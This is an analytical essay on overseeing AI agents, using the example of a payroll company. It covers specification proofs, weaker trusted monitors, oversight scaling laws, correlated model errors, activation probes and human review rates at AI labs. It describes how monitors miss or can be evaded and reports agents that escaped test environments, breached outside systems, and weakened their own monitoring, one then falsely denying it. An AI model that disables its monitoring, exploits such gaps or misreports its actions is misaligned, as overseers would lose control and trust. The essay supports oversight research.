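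An agent could in principle prove this about its change, and a kernel could check the proof. A reviewer would not have to spot the line that wrote salaries to a public log, because the log's contents would differ between the two runs and the proof would fail.

But it would fail only if the definition of "visible" included the log. The setting that made the log public belonged to another team, and whoever wrote the specification might not have known about it. A definition that covered only the content of the program's replies would also miss a program that took longer to answer when salaries were high.

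The definition can also be too strict. Suppose the company has to publish its total wage bill. The total depends on salaries, so noninterference forbids publishing it. The specification's author could allow this by comparing only databases with the same total. If the company later publishes a total for each department, the author might extend the exception in the same way. Every proof would still pass, even though the total for a department with one employee reveals that employee's salary.

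Harmlessness is much harder to specify because it has no agreed definition. Whether a change to a tax form does harm depends on next year's tax law, how employees read the form and what they do about it. A company can specify particular harms exactly, such as paying anyone less than the minimum wage or deleting a record without a backup, but as with planted faults, the list covers only what somebody thought of.

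A partial specification could still be very useful. Suppose the payroll company writes one that covers 40 per cent of the bad changes its agents make, and requires every change to come with a proof that it meets the specification. The kernel can check all 10,000 changes a day. If the engineers also audit a random 300 for problems the specification doesn't cover, the chance of stopping a given bad change rises from 1.8 per cent to about 41 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.018). If the agents' output grows tenfold, that chance falls only to about 40 per cent, because the kernel can still check every change.

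However, the company shouldn't expect the checker to keep catching bad changes, because agents can run it themselves and will fix the mistakes it finds before they submit. Nearly all the bad changes that still arrive will be of kinds the specification doesn't cover, and for those the chance is still 1.8 per cent, or 0.18 per cent after the tenfold growth.

### Which auditing tasks survive a large capability gap

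| Task | What the reviewer needs | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a fault that someone has demonstrated | The means to repeat the demonstration | Yes |
| Confirm a proof of an exact statement | A sound checker | Yes |
| Confirm a measured result | Control of the test, and the means to rerun it | Yes, for what the test measures |
| Decide whether a statement or test captures what people want | An understanding of the subject | Only while people have that understanding |
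| Judge whether research is important or well directed | Judgement comparable to the researcher's | No |
| Certify that work does no harm of any kind | A complete account of possible harms | No, and it is doubtful even without a gap |

The fourth task matters most to an organisation that relies on the first three. It is a far smaller job than reading all of the agents' work, and people can do it slowly and together before any agent starts. At the payroll company, a handful of engineers could spend a month defining "visible", and agents would have no permission to edit the definition.

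But more advanced subjects tend to need longer specifications. Buzzard points to a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Just stating the conjecture takes more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Those lines at least describe concepts that mathematicians invented and have taught for decades. If an AI system's most useful results depended on concepts it had invented, people would have to learn those concepts before they could tell what a verified proof established.

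## Can a weaker trusted model do the reviewing instead?

A proof checker can catch the bad changes that somebody has managed to specify. Catching the rest takes judgement, and the payroll company's engineers have time to review only 300 of the 10,000 changes that arrive each day. The company could choose a language model it trusts not to sabotage the work, have it read every change, and ask the engineers to review only the ones it flags.

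monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that AI developers use internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own models.

### How a model reads everything and passes on a little

Running a second large model over everything the first one does is expensive, so designers usually run a cheap check first. Inc. Russia describes Watcher, a product from the testing organisation Apollo Research that examines a coding agent's actions before the agent takes them. A fast general filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised algorithm, which can block the action or prompt a person to confirm it.

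Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations used to add 23 per cent to the cost of running a model. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a costly one only on the small share that looked risky. For example, if the costly check would add 23 per cent when run on all traffic, and the light check flags 3 per cent of traffic, the costly check adds about 0.7 per cent (0.23 × 0.03), plus the cost of the light check.

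The thorough check covers only the changes the filter flags, though, so it can't catch bad ones the filter misses. If the filter flags 90 per cent of bad changes and the thorough check catches 90 per cent of those, the two together catch 81 per cent.

The checker also needs a record of the agent's work. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) points out that a company may have a capable monitor but lack the logs or the view of the agent's tools needed to use it well. If the payroll company rents its agent from a developer, it might see each finished change but not how the agent arrived at it.

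### The case for an imperfect checker

A checker can be useful without being very good, because it can read every change. If it recognises only one bad change in ten, it still catches 10 per cent of them, while flawless engineers who read 3 per cent of the changes catch 3 per cent. It also doesn't get tired. In the Claude Code experiment, an automated classifier stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 14 per cent.

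Sometimes people have no practical alternative to using AI for the review. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of three outside auditors of an incident involving about 12,000 agents, said there was too much data for anyone to work out what happened without AI, according to Inc. Russia.

A checker might also deter a misaligned agent from trying anything. Suppose the agent gains G if a bad change gets through, and loses L if the checker catches it, because the company will then retrain or withdraw it. If the checker's detection rate is d, the attempt is worth making only when:

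(1 − d) × G > d × L

If an agent would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 50 per cent detection rate is enough to deter it. If it would lose nine times as much, 10 per cent is enough. This argument is theoretical and assumes that the agent knows about the check and weighs consequences this way. It is weakest for the most dangerous acts, because success might leave no one able to retrain the agent. The agent might also wait for a better opportunity, and deterrence doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

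Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, has a more ambitious hope. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he describes building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well. He thinks this is much easier than aligning a system smarter than its makers. Trusting the model more than ourselves is a reasonable standard, since the human reviewers it would replace are not very reliable, but someone still has to decide whether it deserves that trust.

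### Two grounds for trusting a checker

A company can trust a checker because the checker is too weak to do much harm, or because evidence supports its good behaviour.

A small model's goals hardly matter if testers try hard to get it to carry out a complicated deception and it always fails. This makes weakness a convenient reason to trust a model. But the skills a model needs to find a salary leak overlap with the skills it needs to hide one. The payroll company's old checker falls further behind each time the company installs a stronger agent. If the company installs a stronger checker to keep up, it can no longer argue that the checker is too weak to be dangerous.

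The company then has to rely on evidence that the checker behaves well, such as test results and a clean record. But it wanted a checker because it didn't have enough evidence of this kind to trust the agent. If tests could establish that a strong checker behaves well, similar tests could presumably do the same for an equally strong agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, makes the related objection that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

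The argument isn't quite circular, because the checker's job is much narrower than the agent's. The payroll agent edits files and runs commands, while the checker only reads a change and returns "flag" or "pass". A checker with no other powers can do serious damage only by passing something bad, so the agent has to go wrong as well. The company can therefore accept weaker evidence about the checker than about the agent. This helps much less if the two are versions of the same model, since one flaw in their training could affect both.

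monika_j and Hobbhahn treat the claim that monitors would detect a rogue agent and the claim that the monitors can be trusted as separate claims for outside evaluators to test. That seems right, because the same choice of model can help with one and hurt the other. A small old model may be easy to trust and miss nearly everything, while the newest model may be excellent at finding faults and no easier to trust than the agent.

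In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) of the research organisation Transluce proposes building a model specifically for oversight. It would train on a large collection of experiments on one other model, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. If asked whether the other model cheats on tests, for example, it should turn the question into a testable criterion and produce data that meets it. People could then examine the data instead of taking the answer on trust. Such data could also reveal that a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, which is another of Steinhardt's questions, but couldn't rule one out.

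### How success changes with the capability gap

None of this shows how much weaker than the agent a checker can be and still be useful. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) was the first attempt to express the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap between the two.

They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger model trying to get past it, and they scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability:

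1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

An overseer has a 50 per cent chance of success when the ratings are equal, and about a 9 per cent chance when it is 400 points behind.

Each model's general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Engels and colleagues had the models play one another and gave each model two more ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They compared these with the general ratings to measure how much extra general ability helped each side. They expected a model's game ratings to stay flat while it was too weak to play, rise as its general ability increased, and level off once it played perfectly.

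The four games were Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden enemy), a debate in which a judge picks the correct side, a search for hidden faults in short programs, and a simulated contest between an AI company's model and its monitor.

| Game | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
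| Hidden faults in code | Helps both sides, opponents more | 10.0% |
| Simulated contest | Helps the monitor, hardly helps its opponent | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. None of the four results would reassure a company whose agent was 400 points ahead of its checker, and the estimates fall further as the gap widens. The estimates already assume the best number of intermediate overseers, so a weak model overseeing a much stronger one directly would do no better.

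These are projections from lines fitted to the results, and they assume the lines continue without levelling off. In the code games that the models actually played, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger models won more often because they more often produced a working program, not because they were better at hiding a fault. The 10 per cent figure might be too pessimistic for this game. But people could often see the faults easily, and a real change to a payroll system may be spread over many files.

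Engels and colleagues list other weaknesses in their study. They told the models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may behave differently. Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability because it partly reflects what people like to read. Acting out an escape in a story is very different from attempting one.

The study's models are old by now, and later papers have mostly used the idea without updating the numbers, so a company shouldn't read 400 points as a safety limit for today's models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the study as background to a different method, which it calls complementary. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* borrows the idea that oversight capacity is scarce and applies it to a company's access to logs.

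The comparison between games may stay valid longer than the percentages. Engels and colleagues recommend arrangements that favour the overseer when both sides are equally able, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. Extra ability did help overseers more than their opponents in three of the four games, but the overseers' estimated chances of winning those games at a gap of 400 were still poor, so that advantage isn't enough by itself.

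### Chains of successive checkers

Developers can divide a large capability gap between reviewer and agent into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the agent. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

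Suppose the payroll agent is 800 points above the checker in general ability. In this imaginary game, each general point adds one point to a player's rating on either side, and an overseer that is as able as its opponent has a 400-point advantage. Their formula then gives:

| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance at each step | Chance for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
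| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work much better than one, though even the best chain fails two times in three. With eight steps, each one is less likely to fail, but there are too many chances for failure.

If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, the chain lowers the chance of success from 1 per cent with one step to 0.3 per cent with four. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case. A company would therefore need to know that its form of checking favours the overseer before it built a chain.

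The multiplication assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The steps may depend on each other, which could make the result better or worse. For example, a model that passes its tests with a hidden flaw might train or approve a successor with the same flaw.

A chain also changes why the company trusts each model. It can trust the first model because that model is weak, but it has to trust every later one on evidence, most of which comes from the previous model. By the fourth step, the engineers may be relying on tests they couldn't have designed, graded by a model they couldn't have assessed directly.

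### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Adding a human reviewer to a model reviewer catches more bad changes only if the person catches some that the model misses. Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of bad changes, the person misses 40 per cent, and both read every change. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4 per cent (0.1 × 0.4). If the person misses everything the model misses, together they still miss 10 per cent. The person's value as a second check therefore depends on their detection rate on the changes the model misses, which may be far below their overall rate of 60 per cent.

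Some evidence suggests that people do worse on the cases a model gets wrong. In the Claude Code experiment, people stopped only 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier had let through, well below their overall rate. The laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study also did much worse than usual on the questions that the model got wrong. This is to be expected, since some items are hard for both people and models.

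Models' errors may overlap with each other even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. For a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

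Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of one model's mistakes that another would miss. The figure matters most when a checker answers the question itself and compares answers. Suppose the checker is also wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the checker passes 30 per cent of the agent's errors as correct. If their wrong answers matched only at the random rate, it would pass about 17 per cent.

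Using a checker from another company helps only a little. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on one set and seven on the other. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. This correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will still both be right or both be wrong 82 per cent of the time.

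They also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

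In Kim and colleagues' study, the judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A weaker checker will mostly be too harsh, because it can't confirm a right answer when its own answer is wrong. Suppose a checker answers 80 questions in 100 correctly and an agent answers 95. The checker must disagree with at least 15 of the agent's correct answers, while the agent has made only five mistakes. If the agent improves to 99, the checker produces at least 19 false alarms and can catch at most one mistake. At 10,000 changes a day, engineers who can read 300 would get at least 1,900 false alarms.

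A checker that looks for faults in the work instead of redoing it might do better. These studies also used exam questions and older models, and neither measured how often two models miss the same fault in a long code change. Still, a company that multiplies its checkers' miss rates together will probably underestimate how often they all miss the same fault, and the trend with accuracy suggests that better models won't fix this by themselves.

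### Evidence from inside the model

Most monitors read an agent's actions and its written reasoning. The reasoning can be very revealing. Inc. Russia reports that Zack Korman, who runs a monitoring company, compared such reasoning to malware that announces it is malware.

This source of evidence may not last. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

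A monitor could instead read the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. The simplest version is a small classifier trained to tell activations recorded while a model behaves well from those recorded while it behaves badly. The company Goodfire sells a product that works with such classifiers, arguing that internal signals are harder to fake than outward behaviour.

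A small classifier could partly escape the dilemma about trust. It is too simple to have plans of its own, so a company can trust it. It may also not fall behind as a small language model would, because it draws its information from inside the strong model. But the company needs good examples of bad behaviour to train it, and has to retrain it for each new agent.

Anthropic has also built a tool that turns activations into sentences, as The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* explains. One module describes an activation in words, and a second reconstructs the activation's numbers from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, which rewards descriptions that preserve the activation's information.

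In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail an engineer and gave an ethical reason. It never mentioned in its visible reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the tool's descriptions included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs more than 5 per cent of the time that the model recognised a test. In most of the 16, the model hardly ever mentioned this in its visible reasoning.

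This is valuable to an auditor because a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would in actual use. But the descriptions may not be true. The training rewards text that lets the second module rebuild the numbers, and a sentence could do that while misleading a human reader. People need an independent way to check the descriptions before relying on them.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools like these, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. His team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams have chosen to work on partial evidence that is useful now, so a company can't expect a full account of its checker's aims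 soon.

All of this requires access to the activations, so if the payroll company rents its agent, it has to rely on the developer to do the monitoring.

### What is left for people

People would still settle the cases that the checker flags. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. When the system flags a possible violation, a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of the subject. Cybersecurity analysts already do this kind of work. Thousands of alerts arrive each day, many of them false, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres report burnout.

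Human reviewers can also release bad changes that the checker caught. Suppose the payroll company's checker blocks 90 per cent of bad changes, and engineers then review each blocked change and release those they think are fine. If they recognise 60 per cent of the bad ones, they release the other 40 per cent, and the share of bad changes stopped falls from 90 per cent to 54 (0.9 × 0.6). The company still needs the engineers, because if the checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound changes, it blocks about 100 of them a day.

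The engineers may catch more than 60 per cent of the bad changes that are flagged, since a flagged change is much more likely to be bad than a random one and the checker can include a reason with each flag. The company could require two engineers to approve any flagged change that touches salaries before it is released. If their misses were independent, the share of bad changes stopped would rise to about 76 per cent (0.9 × 0.84).

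Somebody has to write the rules for which changes a person sees. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls these rules escalation policies and describes oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention. Even an alert engineer can't act on a change they never see because of a badly written rule.

Testing the checker may be a better use of engineers' time than reading flagged changes. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for companies that use agents, requires them to measure the oversight system because it could otherwise fail without anyone noticing. A company can test the checker with as many planted faults as it likes, since the checker doesn't get tired. If it finds all of 3,000 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of those kinds is probably below 0.1 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 3 ÷ 3,000).

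Testing a checker with planted faults measures how well it detects faults, but gives much weaker evidence that it can be trusted. A checker could find every planted fault and still let one particular change through if it had some reason to.

The engineers should also read some of the changes that the checker passed, to look for faults nobody thought to plant. Suppose they read 3,000 of these over a month and find nothing wrong. Since they recognise only 60 per cent of bad changes, they can conclude only that probably fewer than 1 in 600 of the passed changes is bad (3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.6)). At 10,000 changes a day, that still allows up to 17 bad ones. If the engineers tend to miss what the checker misses, the true number could be higher.

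Outsiders can do some of the testing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against the company. Outside testers have less reason to want a good result, though they depend on the company for access.

The tests expire whenever the company upgrades the agent, because a checker that could follow the old agent's work may not be able to follow the new one's. The company then has to test the checker again and perhaps replace it, which reopens the question of trust. Engels and colleagues calculate how the risk builds up if each of these occasions has the same chance p of failing and a single failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after k upgrades is:

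(1 − p)^k

If p is 5 per cent, the chance falls to one half after 13 or 14 upgrades. With a new model every three months, that takes less than three and a half years. The payroll company can lower p by keeping the old agent in use until a checker has passed its tests on the new one, but it then has to go without the better agent during testing.

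## What does human review amount to inside AI companies?

AI developers face the payroll company's problem on a much larger scale. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, and by November Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code the company merged. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures from company reports. Some of the agents work on the code, tests and training of the next model, so a bad change that gets past review could also weaken later checks.

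### The layers that companies disclose

Anthropic listed its layers of monitoring in a February 2026 risk report. Staff may notice odd behaviour while using the models, an automatic monitor checks Claude Code sessions afterwards, other monitoring covers proposed code changes, and a response process handles anything detected.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used public documents from Anthropic and OpenAI to work out how the layers of automated monitoring and human review fit together. A highly capable model monitors an agent's messages, reasoning and commands. Further automated stages discard most of its flags and summarise the rest. A small team reads a minority of those cases and passes the worrying ones to safety or security staff.

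OpenAI has reported that its monitor covers about 99.9 per cent of internal coding traffic and that review takes around 30 minutes. It also reported that about 1,000 cases of moderate severity went to staff over five months. That is about seven a day, which people can plausibly read with care.

Human review at Anthropic is narrower. The company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and one in every one to two million overall. In April, it had reported that people read about 30 a week.

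Anthropic has said that an AI reviewer screens code and staff then review it before it enters a shared codebase. The AI reviewer mostly covers infrastructure code, because researchers are less consistent about merging their experimental code into the main codebase.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research conclude that people review less than 0.01 per cent of internal agent activity. Their figure counts the cases that monitors pass to people. It seems to leave out code review and engineers who watch their own agents, so total human attention is higher. But some of that attention may be shallow. One developer acknowledged, in a report that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Apollo sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

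People still set the research direction at these companies and make the important decisions about whether to train or release a model, but that may change. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic expects that models about as capable as its own research scientists would routinely carry out significant technical work "with very little human oversight".

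### Are fifty transcripts a week enough?

Human review of 50 transcripts a week could be enough if the automated stages select the right ones and no more than 50 are dangerous. If 500 are dangerous, people would see only a tenth of them even with perfect ranking.

The companies have published little about how well this selection works. To test their monitors, they write synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

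Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. As Carlucci and colleagues note, the update also acknowledges that Anthropic had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model. The public record therefore contains some evidence about the automated first stage and almost none about the final human stage.

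### What safety engineers found in the published plans

Carlucci and colleagues asked what could still go wrong despite all these layers. They modelled a typical developer rather than a particular company, and applied three methods that engineers use to study accidents in which no single part failed.

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis treats a company's published policies like an early design for a machine. For each control in the policies, the analyst asks who operates it, what it acts on, and how the operator finds out whether it worked. The researchers examined 21 such controls and recorded about 50 gaps and points that needed checking.

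The documents named no operator for four of the controls: keeping the rules on a model's access up to date, assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator. They did name an executive who can approve a model for temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody responsible for narrowing its use later. Each company may well have people doing all of these jobs, but outsiders can't check.

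The documents also did not specify who writes the rules that automated controls enforce, such as the list of commands an agent may run without approval. The payroll company's engineers could check every change against such a list without noticing that the list had grown from 20 commands to 200 in a year.

Barrett and colleagues used the second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, to describe control as a loop. Analysts use it to examine how each action by a controller could cause harm by being absent, unnecessary, badly timed or cut short. For example, safety staff may order an agent to stop when it has already done the damage. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the alert may be waiting in a queue or the staff may need someone's permission.

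Thirty minutes is quick for a human review, but an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. At 10,000 changes a day, the payroll company's agents would submit about 200 more changes while the alert waited. The 30 minutes start only when the interaction ends, so if an agent works for eight hours before the monitor reads the session, a mistake in the first minute could go unreviewed for eight and a half hours.

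The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, looks for harm that arises when ordinary variations in several people's work combine. In this model, most of the important information comes together when a reviewer decides whether to merge a change. The reviewer has the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's rules and, in principle, the monitor's risk score. But the monitor reads finished sessions, so its score may arrive after the merge, and in practice the reviewer usually decides without it.

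### How working controls could decline

The same analysis produced four ways in which a well-designed system could get worse without any part of it breaking.

One risk is that several controls loosen together. Staff under pressure to work faster grant exceptions to an agent's permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the number of changes grows. Each decision may be reasonable. But suppose the payroll company has three independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of bad changes. Together they let 0.1 per cent through. If each check loosens until it misses 20 per cent, 0.8 per cent get through, eight times as many. The true figure would probably be higher, because checks that loosen for the same reasons are likely to start missing the same changes.

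A model upgrade can suddenly create a gap in monitoring, because staff tuned the monitor to the old model. This is most likely when a company gives its own employees a new model before testing is finished.

AI-written code can also become the standard by which people judge new code. Each agent reads the existing codebase before it starts work, including earlier agents' changes. Over months, agents write more of the tests and documentation too. If the payroll agents habitually log too much, the engineers will eventually see verbose logs everywhere and stop finding them odd.

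The last pattern concerns the explanation an agent submits with its code. A reviewer who reads "adds logging to help with debugging" will tend to check whether the change adds logging, and may not ask what else it does. Carlucci and colleagues stress that this can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A company could ask reviewers to write down what the code does before they see the explanation, although this would slow them down.

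All these findings come from public documents, and nobody has confirmed that the patterns occur in practice. The third method normally requires analysts to watch people work, but these analysts could only read how the companies describe the work. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and they accept that other analysts would have drawn the system differently. They did not estimate how likely or serious each problem is, because that would require incident histories and review records that only the companies have. Their analysis of the four patterns also assumes that agents are not trying to get around the controls.

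### DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind explicitly relied on human oversight in a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. To do the same under similar oversight, an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have some understanding of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, so the company concluded that the model could not cause severe harm in this way.

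Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. DeepMind had labelled its evidence for the premise about employees "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had been sufficient, with no formal threat model, worked example or case study. DeepMind's paper also did not explain which teams would use the model or who would check its work.

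They also offered counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and Knight Capital's losses also began with a botched installation. Both were accidents, so neither directly refutes DeepMind's premise, which is about sabotage. But they show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage before anyone can respond, so a saboteur who needed only one such change would not have to stay hidden for long.

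The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI systems work faster and produce more than staff, and many copies of one system can make the same mistake at once. A company therefore can't assume that oversight that works well for its employees will work for its agents.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing a safety case clear enough to criticise. The reviewers called it unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, and praised the company for releasing its tests. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but had little other involvement. It may have had supporting analysis that it didn't publish. The reviewers said the gaps in the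 safety case reflected the state of the whole field.

Anthropic has had a similar result from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The safety-engineering criticisms are not fully independent of one another. Sean Fillingham and James Walpole worked on both the DeepMind review and Carlucci and colleagues' paper, and Fillingham and Stephen Barrett also contributed to the earlier analysis of control as a loop. Some of the agreement among these criticisms is therefore agreement within one small group using related methods.

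### What review missed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show how long problems can last inside companies that have these layers. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude was supposed to work in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar cites the company's own account that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking for such incidents on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

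In a later search, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had picked out. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. So AI review could find the incidents once somebody knew what to look for. A larger team of reviewers might not have helped in April if nobody had thought to check whether the simulation was really cut off.

Sometimes nothing reaches the reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's filters from blocking dangerous requests by outside contractors. The setting also turned off logging, so no one received flagged conversations for eleven months. This case concerned possible misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but a similar mistake could leave an agent's reviewers with nothing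 to read.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It then described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Whatever the cause, the two cases are a reason not to let an agent change the monitoring it works under, and not to rely on its own account of what it did.

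Another delay affected people outside the company. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable. The owners of an affected system can't look for damage until they know about the breach, even if the company's reviewers discover it quickly.

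These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems review caught early or how many remain undiscovered. They also make the more open companies look worse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz found some of Anthropic's August disclosures alarming but took them as a moderately positive sign, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them.

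### Outside evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts by outsiders to examine these arrangements from inside the companies. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

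In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had less time and access than the companies' own reviewers, and they could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Like those reviewers, they had too much material to analyze themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

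Anthropic and OpenAI later made longer arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Under OpenAI's November agreements, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

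Six people can't read the work of 30,000 agents, but they can test the people and models that do. For example, they could insert synthetic attacks into the monitoring system and see where each one stops. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators check whether monitors cover the important activity, whether they flag harmful behaviour, and whether the right people review the flags. They want this work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and want evaluators to disclose when a redaction affects their conclusions.

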